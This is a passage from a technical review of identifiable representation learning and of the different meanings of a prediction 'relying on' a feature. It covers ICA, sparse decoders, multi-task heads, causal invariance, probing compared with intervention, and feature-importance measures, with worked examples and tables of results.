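The constants K and K′ depend on the variances of the original features in different directions and on the measure of non-Gaussianity that ICA uses. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so it magnifies errors in directions with little variance. The theorem does not assume that independent factors produced the data.

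Theorem 3 adds conditions under which the learned features approximately match the true factors, up to a signed permutation. The true factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the true mixing function must be smooth, invertible and nearly distance-preserving. The autoencoder must also reconstruct the data perfectly, using a decoder that nearly preserves distances. The map from the true factors to the learned features is then nearly rigid, and ICA can remove the rotation. The error in the match depends on how much the mixing function and the decoder distort distances.

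The white-square images show when the assumption about mixing is plausible. Moving a square sideways by one pixel changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal steps in position change the image equally. The same step changes more pixels if the square is larger, so when size also varies, the mixing function stretches distances by different amounts. This distortion is bounded if the size stays within fixed limits.

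### Disentanglement on four data sets

Nelson and colleagues tested the method on three sets of computer-generated images and on MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot. They compared it with three autoencoders designed for disentanglement. Modularity measures how close each feature comes to encoding only one factor, explicitness measures how well the features capture each factor, and compactness measures how close a single feature comes to being enough for each factor. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

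| Method | Shapes3D modularity | MPI3D modularity | Falcor3D modularity | Isaac3D modularity | Average modularity | Average explicitness | Average compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
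| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Adding ICA raised the average modularity of the plain autoencoder from 0.39 to 0.65, the highest of the five methods. This is good evidence that much of the mixing in its features was linear. But the gain was very small on the robot photographs, where all three specialised methods did better. Average explicitness also rose, from 0.76 to 0.83. ICA cannot add information to the features, so this gain probably has another source, such as a different weight decay setting.

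Nelson and colleagues took the scores of the specialised methods from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them. As in that paper, they used the known factors to choose each method's settings. Someone without labels could not do this and should expect worse results.

ICA had a more modest effect on the pre-trained networks described in the previous section. A rigid alignment fitted to both networks shows how much of the mismatch between individual features a rotation can remove. ICA, which processes each network separately, removed 25% of that amount for the language models, 59% and 38% for the two pairs of masked autoencoders, and 40% for ResNet-18. Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large model of cell images, where it helped separate biological from technical variation.

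Theorem 2 is the easiest result in this section to test, since a user can train the autoencoder twice and compare the features after ICA. Reconstruction error and the non-Gaussianity of the features are also easy to measure. Nelson and colleagues admit that the bound on distance distortion is difficult to test. A user can estimate how much the decoder distorts distances around particular inputs, but these estimates don't give the worst case. For the true mixing function, even these estimates require known factors.

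### Side information for a frozen diffusion model

These methods don't require training a large network from scratch. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, added identifiable features to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained a diffusion model on videos, froze its weights, and converted each video frame into the model's internal representation. They then trained only a small encoder on that representation, using TCL or a related contrastive method. If the representation is a smooth, injective function of the physical state in the video, it can replace x in the earlier theorems, and their guarantees still hold.

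The videos came from simulations with known states, such as positions and velocities. The next table compares TCL with an iVAE. Here, R² is the share of the variance in the true state that a nonlinear regression on the features explains, and MCC uses Pearson correlations.

| Simulation | TCL, R² | TCL, MCC | iVAE, R² | iVAE, MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | 0.998 | 0.694 | 0.998 | 0.714 |
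| Robotics | 1.000 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Two-legged robot | 1.000 | 0.628 | 1.000 | 0.626 |

Together, the features contain almost all the information about the state, but individual features match individual state variables only moderately well. The theorems allow each feature to be a nonlinear function of its factor, but this probably doesn't fully explain the moderate match, since the cubed features in the earlier example still had a Pearson MCC of 0.92. Sandilya and colleagues note that when the assumptions hold only approximately, the method may recover mixtures or groups of factors instead of single ones.

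On the falling objects, they also recovered exactly which state variables in one frame affect which variables in the next. But they used the known states to align the features and gave the procedure the number of causes of each variable. Neither piece of information would be available when a system's true state is unknown.

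## Models identifiable through sparsity, several tasks or interventions

Mixing two factors usually turns zero weights on them into nonzero ones. For example, if a gene responds to only one of two biological processes, its activity depends on both factors after they are rotated by 45 degrees. A researcher who expects many zeros can therefore prefer the original factors to the rotated ones, even if the factors are Gaussian or correlated, in which case linear ICA fails. The zeros may be in the connections between factors and observed variables, or in the prediction heads for several tasks. Experiments that change some factors and leave others alone provide related evidence.

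### Observed variables that depend on few factors

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, built this expectation into a variational autoencoder. Their sparse VAE gives each observed variable x_j a mask w_j with one entry per factor:

x_j = f_j(w_j1 u₁, …, w_jK u_K) + noise.

If w_jk is zero, factor k has no effect on x_j. A prior pushes most entries close to zero but allows a few to be large.

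The identifiability proof relies on anchor variables, which are observed variables that depend on only one factor. Each factor needs at least two anchors that depend on it through the same function. The proof doesn't require knowing in advance which variables are anchors.

Suppose five genes depend linearly on two independent processes, u₁ and u₂, each with variance one. The table gives the genes' weights, or loadings, on these true factors and on the rotated features z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2.

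| Gene | Loading on u₁ | Loading on u₂ | Loading on z₁ | Loading on z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Genes 1 to 4 are anchors for the true factors, but the rotated features have no anchors. If the factors are Gaussian, both versions fit the data equally well, and only the anchor requirement rules out the rotation.

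Anchors alone don't always identify the features. If a sixth gene had the same loadings as gene 5, the features u₁ and 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ would also have two anchors each. Moran and colleagues exclude such alternatives with further assumptions, which make a factor's two anchors covary more with each other than with any other variable. Genes 5 and 6 don't meet this condition because, leaving out noise, their covariance is 0.34 with each other but 0.5 with gene 1.

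With unlimited data, the anchors can be identified from the covariances, and each anchor is a noisy measurement of a single factor. The factors are identifiable up to permutation and a separate invertible function of each factor. They may be correlated, as long as each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other factor.

In a simulation with seven observed variables and two factors with a correlation of 0.6, the sparse VAE started with five factors and correctly discarded three. An ordinary VAE recovered only one of the two true factors well. The theorem doesn't quite cover this simulation, because two of the anchors, u₁ and 2u₁, are different functions. In repeated simulations, the sparse VAE's disentanglement declined only after the correlation passed 0.4.

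On real data the gains were small. The features predicted the type of mouse brain cells with 95% accuracy, compared with 94% for an ordinary VAE, and accuracy says little about whether the features are the right ones. The method also needs each observed variable to have the same meaning in every sample. That is true of a gene but not of a pixel, so the sparse VAE isn't suited to tissue scans. (The sparse autoencoders that researchers apply to language models rest on a different assumption, that few features are active for any one input.)

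### Tasks that use few features

Even if every pixel depends on every factor, a prediction task may depend on only a few of them. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, proved that this sparsity can be enough to identify the features. In their model, many tasks share one encoder, and each task has its own linear head. The true head for a task gives zero weight to every factor the task doesn't need.

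Accuracy alone cannot reveal the right features, because a linear head can compensate for any invertible matrix. But the adjusted head may have fewer zeros than the true one. Suppose that task A is to predict 3u₁ and task B is to predict 2u₂:

| Learned features | Head for task A | Head for task B | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u₁, u₂) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (−2u₂, 3u₁) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 |
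| (u₁, u₁ + u₂) | (3, 0) | (−2, 2) | 3 |
| (u₁, u₂) rotated by 45° | (2.12, 2.12) | (−1.41, 1.41) | 4 |

If each head may use only one feature, one feature must be proportional to u₁ and the other to u₂, so the features are identified up to permutation and scaling. The pattern of zeros also shows which task uses which feature, so an analyst doesn't need a separate step to work that out. If the assumption of sparse tasks is wrong, however, both the features and their assignment to tasks may be wrong.

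When tasks need more than one factor each, a handful of tasks is no longer enough. Suppose there are three factors and three tasks, which predict u₁ + u₂, u₂ + u₃ and u₁ + u₃. An encoder could simply output the three targets. Every head would then use one feature, which is fewer than the true heads use, yet every feature would blend two factors. Lachapelle and colleagues avoid this by assuming infinitely many tasks whose weights vary enough. For tasks that each use two of three factors, the argument runs as follows:

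1. The tasks that use u₁ and u₂ have targets spread over the plane of all weighted sums of u₁ and u₂. If each head may use only two features, some pair of learned features must span this plane.
2. By the same reasoning, another pair spans the plane of u₁ and u₃.
3. There are only three learned features, so the two pairs have one feature in common.
4. That feature lies in both planes, which meet only in multiples of u₁. It therefore matches u₁.

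The general theorem requires that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others. Suppose some tasks use u₁ alone and others use u₁ and u₂, but none uses u₂ without u₁. The encoder could then output z₁ = u₁ and z₂ = u₁ + u₂. A target of 3u₁ + 2u₂ would become z₁ + 2z₂, which still needs two features, so sparsity doesn't favor u₂ over u₁ + u₂. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without their requirement, some groups of factors would remain entangled.

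The theorem also limits each learned head to the number of features the true head uses. Nobody knows that number in practice, so the working method penalises large weights instead. The strength of the penalty is hard to choose, because features that blend the factors can predict new data as well as features that separate them.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on tasks made from the Shapes3D images. With a suitable penalty, the features matched the true factors closely even when the factors were strongly correlated. Ordinary training followed by ICA did much worse in that case, since ICA assumes the factors are independent. On miniImageNet, a benchmark for learning new classes of photographs from a few examples, the heads reached about 30% sparsity without losing accuracy. The true factors of those photographs are unknown, so this result doesn't show that the heads use the right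 features.

### When every task depends on many features

A diagnosis may well depend on many properties of the tissue. If every task uses every factor, the true heads contain no zeros, so limiting the heads to the true number of features rules out no solutions. The features are then identifiable only up to an invertible linear map, and even that requires the tasks' weights to be diverse enough.

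A sparsity penalty can also mislead. If one task is to predict u₁ + u₂ and another is to predict u₁ − u₂, the sparsest heads belong to an encoder that outputs the sum and the difference. Separate training runs could all agree on these features, which would be statistically identifiable but would not match the generating factors u₁ and u₂. Each head would then appear to rely on a single factor, although both tasks depend on both.

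Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, allow such tasks by assuming independent, non-Gaussian factors instead of sparse heads. Let Γ be the matrix of true weights, with one row per task and as many tasks as factors. A model with the lowest possible error satisfies W h(x) = Γu, where W holds the learned heads. If both matrices are invertible, then

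h(x) = W⁻¹Γu.

The learned features are a linear mixture of independent factors, so linear ICA can recover the factors up to permutation and scaling. The heads can then be adjusted to the recovered factors, and their weights show how much each task uses each factor only after this adjustment.

In simulations with 16 and 50 factors, the ICA step clearly improved the match with the true factors when the tasks were to predict numbers, even with half as many tasks as factors. The gains were smaller for yes-or-no tasks, and with 50 factors there was no gain. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the networks not having learned the best possible predictor. They also proved that a single task can be enough if it depends on every factor, but only under very restrictive assumptions. For example, all the factors must have the same distribution after each is rescaled by its weight in the task, and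 the log-density of that distribution must be a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of factors.

### Causes and effects of the target

*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) uses a different pattern across tasks. In each task, some factors affect the target and the target affects the others. For example, if the target is the severity of a lung disease, damage from smoking might be a cause and fluid in the lungs an effect. Chen and colleagues call the effects spurious factors, and assume that the division into causes and effects varies between tasks.

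The method has two stages. The first trains a shared encoder with a linear head for each task. If there are d features and d tasks with linearly independent weights, this determines the features up to an invertible matrix, much as in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. The second stage freezes the encoder and looks for the matrix A in

h(x) = Au + noise.

It models each causal factor as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A spurious factor has its own variance and a mean proportional to the target y. The task and the target together therefore act as an auxiliary variable, as in the iVAE. With 2d + 1 sufficiently different combinations of task and target, the data determine A up to permutation and scaling. Fitting the model also estimates which factors are causal and which are spurious for each task.

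The causal factors are generally dependent once y is known. For example, if y = u₁ + u₂ and y is zero, then u₁ must equal −u₂. Chen and colleagues' model treats the factors as independent given y by treating the weights as completely unknown, which makes the model easy to fit but doesn't match the process they assume. The mismatch did little harm in their simulations. With 200 tasks and up to 50 linearly mixed factors, the MCC was about 99% or higher, compared with 74% to 88% for the iVAE, and the estimated division into causes and effects was always correct. They report that earlier methods based on sparse heads used more than 100,000 tasks.

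They also trained the method five times on 80 properties of 21,263 superconductors and compared the runs. The next table gives the MCC between runs for the final features, and for the first-stage features after the best linear alignment.

| Number of features | Final features | First stage, linearly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| 40 | 46.3% | 78.6% |

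Chen and colleagues infer that at most 10 to 20 of the 80 tasks are independent. This fits the theory, which requires as many independent tasks as features. The true factors are unknown here, so the scores measure only agreement between runs.

In medical imaging, the label is often a cause of the image, because a disease changes the shape of an organ, which changes the image. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) uses this causal direction to learn features and a simple classifier together. It distinguishes core factors, such as the shapes of the heart and lungs, from style factors, such as the patient's build or the scanner. Given the disease, the core factors are independent Gaussians with means and variances that depend on it, while the style factors don't depend on the disease.

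The disease label can thus serve as the auxiliary variable, but an iVAE encoder needs the label as an input, so it cannot be used for diagnosis. Taeb and colleagues therefore train two encoders with a shared decoder. One encoder receives the image and the label, and its training objective identifies the core factors up to permutation and scaling if their distributions change enough between diseases. The other receives only the image, and sharing the decoder forces it to use the same features. The classifier predicts the disease from these features, and a penalty discourages unnecessary core features. Without the encoder that receives the label, the features could be any linear mixture of the core factors with no loss of accuracy.

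The assumption about style is easily violated in practice. If one hospital treats most of the patients with a certain disease, traces of its scanner will vary with the label, and the model cannot distinguish them from effects of the disease.

Identified features also have no names. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) presents two estimators that match learned features to named concepts using few labelled examples, one for linear relationships and one for nonlinear ones. In one comparison, a neural network matched features to concepts slightly better but took 100 times as much computing time.

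### Paired views and interventions

Causal representation learning aims to recover factors that may affect one another, together with the causal relations between them. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, which are experiments that change how a factor arises. According to Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, the factors themselves become identifiable because something about a group of them stays the same across data sets:

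| Evidence | What stays the same for some group of factors |
|---|---|
| Paired views of one object | Their values |
| Data from before and after an intervention | Their distribution |
| A time series in which actions change some factors | How they depend on the previous time step |
| Several tasks | Their relevance to the tasks |

Yao and colleagues prove that if some of an encoder's features keep all the information about the unchanged group of factors and show the same invariance as that group, those features are an invertible function of the group's factors alone. They derive 30 earlier identifiability results as special cases.

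Suppose a laboratory scans every slide on two machines. Two tissue factors, t₁ and t₂, are the same in both scans, but the scanner setting s differs. A feature that depends on s would generally differ between the scans, so requiring the features to agree excludes s. The features (t₁, t₂) agree, but so do (t₁ + t₂², t₂) and every other invertible function of the two tissue factors. Paired views therefore isolate the tissue factors only as a block. A hospital could test whether a diagnosis relies on the tissue or the scanner, but not which tissue property it relies on. Separating t₁ from t₂ would take further pairs that share only one of the two.

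The features outside the block are even less certain. The encoder could output s + t₁ instead of s without losing any information. Yao and colleagues show that recovering s requires s to be independent of the tissue factors and the encoder to keep all the information in the image. These conditions are not enough when there are several scanner factors. For example, if two of them are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the encoder could rotate them by an angle that depends on the tissue. The resulting features would still be statistically independent of the tissue factors, but each would be a function of the tissue factors as well as the scanner factors.

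In a causal chain where u₁ affects u₂ and u₂ affects u₃, an ordinary intervention on u₂ changes the distributions of u₂ and u₃ but not that of u₁. To test whether identification depends on the change being a real intervention, Yao and colleagues simulated one that no real experiment could make. They gave u₂ a new distribution but kept u₃ dependent on the old values of u₂, so the distributions of u₁ and u₃ stayed the same. A nonlinear regression on the features trained to have an unchanged distribution explained 86% of the variance in u₁ and 87% in u₃, but only 7% in u₂. The invariance was evidently enough to identify u₁ and u₃ as a block, without a real intervention. Working out which factor causes which requires further causal assumptions.

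Requiring a feature to have the same distribution in every data set is a weaker constraint than requiring its values to be equal. If each data set had its own encoder, each encoder could convert u₂ to ranks, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every data set. The feature would then look unchanged even though the distribution of u₂ had changed. To avoid this, all the data sets have to share one encoder.

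Yao and colleagues also applied the idea to videos of ants, which they used to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. They penalised differences in prediction error between experiments, which reduced the bias in the estimated effect from 100% of the true effect to 20% on average. This is a practical benefit, but it isn't direct evidence of identifiability, because nobody knows the true factors behind the videos.

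### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Most of the theorems above try to recover every factor, or every factor in a block, although an investigator may care about only a few. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, give up on recovering the whole mixing function. They define a simple concept as a weighted sum v of the factors, such as the redness of an object. To study it, an investigator collects a general data set and then filters it, for instance by keeping images that look about equally red. The filter is noisy, so an image with concept value v has a chance of being kept proportional to

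exp(−(b − v)²/(2σ²)),

where b is the intended value and σ is the size of the noise.

If p_b is the distribution of the data filtered at b, then comparing filters at b and b′ gives

log p_b′(x) − log p_b(x) = (b′ − b)v/σ² + a constant.

The original data distribution and the effect of the mixing function are the same for both filters, so they cancel, as in time-contrastive learning. This leaves the concept value, up to scaling and a shift. The comparison does not depend on the other factors, so they can remain unidentified.

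For n concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 2 data sets, including the unfiltered one, and this number is usually enough. Five concepts would take about seven data sets even if the underlying representation had 1,000 dimensions, whereas Rajendran and colleagues estimate that recovering the whole representation would take about 1,000 data sets. A data set may be filtered on several concepts, but for any two concepts, some data set must be filtered on the first and not the second. Otherwise the two could be blended, as factors can be if the same tasks always use them together. The method doesn't require labels showing which filters produced which data set, because the proof shows that this can be recovered along with the concepts.

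In simulations with nonlinear mixing, the method recovered two concepts from three dimensions with an MCC of 0.96, and four concepts from eight dimensions with an MCC of 0.87. A linear map explained 94% of the variance in both cases, so the lower MCC is probably because the four concepts were still partly mixed. According to the theorem, the savings are largest when a few concepts lie in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but the simulations used at most eight dimensions.

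## What it means for a prediction to rely on a feature

Even if an encoder's features match the generating factors perfectly, the claim that a diagnosis relies on feature 3 is ambiguous, because people use "relies on" and "uses" for at least five different claims. In the table, s is a property of the input, such as the medical centre, q is a probe that predicts s from the representation z, c is the head, and zₖ is feature k.

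| Claim | Quantity |
|---|---|
| The representation contains information about s | I(s; z), the mutual information of s and z |
| A probe can decode s | 1 − min E[(s − q(z))²] / Var(s), with the minimum over a chosen class of probes |
| The head gives feature k weight | wₖ, in a linear head c(z) = w · z + b |
| The output is sensitive to feature k | The average size of ∂c/∂zₖ |
| Changing feature k changes the output | The average of c(z + Δ) − c(z), where the edit Δ changes only zₖ |

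Mutual information measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about s, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The formulas for mutual information and decoding don't include the head, so these quantities describe the representation, not the prediction.

For a linear head, the output's gradient with respect to feature k, or its sensitivity to that feature, equals the weight wₖ. Adding δ to the feature changes the output by wₖδ. The weight depends on the feature's units, so comparing the weights of two features requires a common scale, such as one standard deviation of each.

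### Where the claims disagree

A representation can contain information that a linear probe misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one number stores two properties, as z = s₁ − s₂. Each property is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear probe explains half the variance of s₁ for any p. A probe that outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise is wrong only when both properties are 1. At p = 0.05, this probe explains about 95% of the variance.

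A probe may also decode something that the head ignores, such as the style label that Sevetlidis appended to the features of object pictures.

A feature can have a nonzero weight without affecting any prediction on real data. If the features z₁ and z₂ always have the same value in real data, the prediction head z₁ − z₂ always outputs zero. Changing z₁ alone would change the output, but in real data z₁ never changes without z₂.

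With a nonlinear head, sensitivity and intervention can also give different results. Suppose c(z) = ReLU(zₖ − 1) and zₖ is below 1 for every input. The gradient is then zero at every input, yet raising zₖ to 3 raises the output to 2. A claim about intervention also needs to specify which edit is made, because setting a feature to zero, setting it to its average, adding a fixed amount and copying its value from another input can all have different effects.

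### Decoding compared with use

Research on language models has long distinguished between decoding a property from a model's representations and showing that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains that a probe for parts of speech may instead detect word frequency, which is correlated with them, and that later layers may never use the property. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that probes can be highly accurate for properties a model doesn't need for its task.

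A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answers from the representation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a test for this that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them, so its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one shows how much of its performance to attribute to the representation.

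This test favours simple probes, but other researchers prefer flexible ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz that makes the disagreement easier to understand:

probe's cross-entropy loss = H(s) − I(s; z) + probe's approximation error,

where H(s) is the uncertainty about s before seeing z. A high loss can mean that z contains little information or that the probe is poor at extracting it. A more flexible probe can reduce the approximation error, so it gives a better estimate of the information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) suggests also running the prediction in reverse, from the property to the representation. But none of these improvements brings the head into the calculation.

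Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, involves the rest of the network. The investigator repeatedly removes the directions from which a linear probe can decode a property, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. Removing the same number of random directions serves as a control. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

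*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that process both images and text. A probe was at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both models. Editing a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but editing one or several directions in BAGEL produced no spatially selective effect.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined individual features of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a network's activations as sparse combinations of many learned directions. They asked the model to answer deceptively whether statements were true or false, and ranked the SAE's features in two ways:

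- Probe alignment was the size of p · dᵢ, where p holds the weights of a truth probe and dᵢ is the direction of feature i.
- Sensitivity was the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's activity.

The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would produce fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The difference narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, where removing the shared features flipped 12% and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. A feature's alignment with the probe is therefore some evidence that the model uses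 it, but much weaker evidence than the probe's accuracy might suggest. The flips also didn't make the model more truthful; in one test, 86 of 90 went from "True" to "False".

### Levels of evidence

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature. The last column of the table relates them to the claims above.

| Level | What it asserts | Related claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores z | Information |
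| 2. Accessibility | A decoder from a stated class reaches a stated accuracy | Decoding |
| 3. Identification | The data determine the feature's direction up to order, sign and scale | None |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing z with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour | Intervention on all of z |
| 5. Causal deployment | Editing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Intervention on zₖ |
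| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions | Intervention on zₖ and other parts |

Weight and sensitivity have no level of their own. They give the effect of a small edit to a known head, which supports a claim at level 5 but doesn't establish the pathway. Shi and colleagues stress that the levels don't form a chain of implications. A probe can read a feature's value even if the data don't determine the feature's direction, and knowing the direction doesn't show how the network uses the feature. Identifiability theorems concern level 3, so they prove nothing about reliance on their own.

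Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, an investigator may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If editing the activations changes the refusal rate, the edit has an effect under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the investigator has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of attack. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a certain edit would have made the model refuse a request that it answered.

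Information and decoding concern association, while weight, sensitivity and the effect of an edit concern interventions on the head. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a fully known, deterministic head, because anyone can rerun the same input with the edit. Their view is more convincing for a question such as "What would the diagnosis have been if another hospital had scanned this tissue?", because answering it requires knowing how every feature would have changed.

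They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The result depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use to mean only "lets a probe decode".

### Two copies of one feature

Correlated features cause a problem that better knowledge of the features cannot solve. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ both equal the same factor u, and that the target is 2u. Then every head of the form

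c(z) = a z₁ + (2 − a) z₂

predicts the target perfectly. The table shows three of them for an input with u = 1.

| Head | Prediction | Effect of setting z₁ to 0 | Effect of setting z₂ to 0 | Effect of setting both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2z₁ | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| z₁ + z₂ | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 5z₁ − 3z₂ | 2 | −5 | +3 | −2 |

The encoder is the same in all three cases, so no theorem about encoders can determine which copy a prediction relies on. An analyst can read the weights of a particular head, but those weights depend on how the head was trained. For example, a penalty on squared weights selects z₁ + z₂, while a penalty on the absolute size of the weights is the same for every value of a from 0 to 2.

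Changing both copies together has the same effect for every head, because real inputs with u = 0 also have z₁ = z₂ = 0, and the heads agree on real inputs. A claim about the pair can therefore be well defined even if claims about the individual copies are not.

Features that are almost copies cause nearly the same problem. If z₁ and z₂ have variance one and a correlation of 0.99, and the target is z₁ + z₂, the head 2z₁ has a mean squared error of 0.02, which is 0.5% of the target's variance. An error this small may be hard to detect with a small or noisy data set.

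Statisticians call the models that perform almost as well as the best one a Rashomon set. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) examines such a set in a problem where the true predictors were features 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, and the two received similar importance scores. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) points out that someone can exploit the choice among accurate models by picking one that supports their preferred explanation.

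*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, a ranking faithful to the head 2z₁ puts z₁ first, and one faithful to the head 2z₂ puts z₂ first, so a single ranking cannot be faithful to both unless it leaves the order of the two features open. The theorem concerns the whole set of good models, so it doesn't rule out an accurate description of one deployed model.

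### Sharing credit between dependent features

A common importance measure removes a feature, refits the head and records how much the error rises. For squared error, the expected rise is

E[Var(μ(z) | z₋ₖ)],

where μ(z) is the best prediction from all the features and z₋ₖ contains every feature except zₖ. Both copies score zero, because each one can replace the other. This is useful to someone who wants to drop unnecessary measurements, but a reader might wrongly conclude that neither feature has anything to do with the target.

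Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, propose a measure for the different task of describing which features carry the predictive signal. Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI) has three steps:

1. Convert the features z into independent features v. By default, each vⱼ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the conversion moves points as little as possible, with some smoothing.
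2. Score each independent feature by E[Var(η(v) | v₋ⱼ)], where η(v) is the expected target given v.
3. Pass the scores back to the original features. The score of zₖ is Σⱼ E[Var(η(v) | v₋ⱼ) (∂Sₖ/∂vⱼ)²], where Sₖ(v) is the expected value of zₖ given v.

For the two copies, let u be Gaussian with variance one. Du and colleagues set v₁ = u and let v₂ be independent noise. The target is then 2v₁, so v₁ scores 4 and v₂ scores 0. Both copies change one-for-one with v₁, so each also scores 4, the full variance of the target. These scores make sense as a description of where the signal appears, but they don't mean that a head needs both copies.

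The scores depend on the independent features chosen in the first step. Call the noise e, and rotate u and e by 45 degrees:

v₁ = (u + e)/√2, v₂ = (u − e)/√2.

These features are also independent standard Gaussians. In terms of them, the target is √2 (v₁ + v₂), so v₁ and v₂ each score 2. Each copy equals (v₁ + v₂)/√2, which gives it a score of 2 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 2. The data, the target and the original features are unchanged, but each copy's score has halved. The cause is the same rotation that prevents linear ICA from recovering Gaussian factors. The classical formula for linear regression that DFI extends also gives 2 for each copy as the correlation between the copies approaches one.

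Du and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and describe DFI as a family of measures. The measures differ in how they penalize moving points, how the independent features are distributed and how much smoothing they apply. Fixing these choices makes the score well defined, and Du and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothing and checking how much it matters. But the choices are still conventions, so a DFI score is informative only when reported with the conversion that produced it.

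DFI also doesn't show which features a particular head uses. All three heads in the table make the same predictions, so they have the same DFI scores. The head 2z₁ doesn't use z₂, yet z₂ scores as high as z₁.

### What observed activations leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study this gap in language models. Researchers often select SAE features whose activity varies with some behaviour, then edit those features to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues ask whether the observations used for selection can determine the effect of the edit. In the notation used here, z contains the activations at one layer, c is the rest of the network, and Δ(z) is the edit. They define the intervention attribution as the mean of the edit times the gradient:

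α(Δ) = E[Δ(z) · ∇c(z)].

This is the average effect of the edit if the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Steering adds the same multiple of a feature's direction for every input. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, so the edit is larger on inputs where the feature is more active.

Observed activations and outputs generally don't determine α. The proof needs only two prompts, with activations zₐ and z_b:

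1. Choose a direction v of length one at right angles to z_b − zₐ.
2. Define a new function c_t(z) = c(z) + t v · (z − zₐ), where t is any number.
3. The added term is zero at zₐ, and also at z_b because v is at right angles to the difference. Both functions therefore give the same outputs for both prompts, and every correlation, probe or importance score computed from these observations is the same.
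4. The gradients differ by tv. Steering by εv therefore has an attribution that is larger by εt under the new function. Since t can be any number, the attribution can be too.

For example, if the activations are (0, 0) and (1, 0), the functions z₁ and z₁ + 5z₂ fit the observations equally well. Raising z₂ by 1 doesn't change the first function's output but raises the second's by 5. The general theorem is that, for any number of prompts, the observations don't determine even the sign of the average edit's effect if that edit is not a weighted sum of differences between observed activations.

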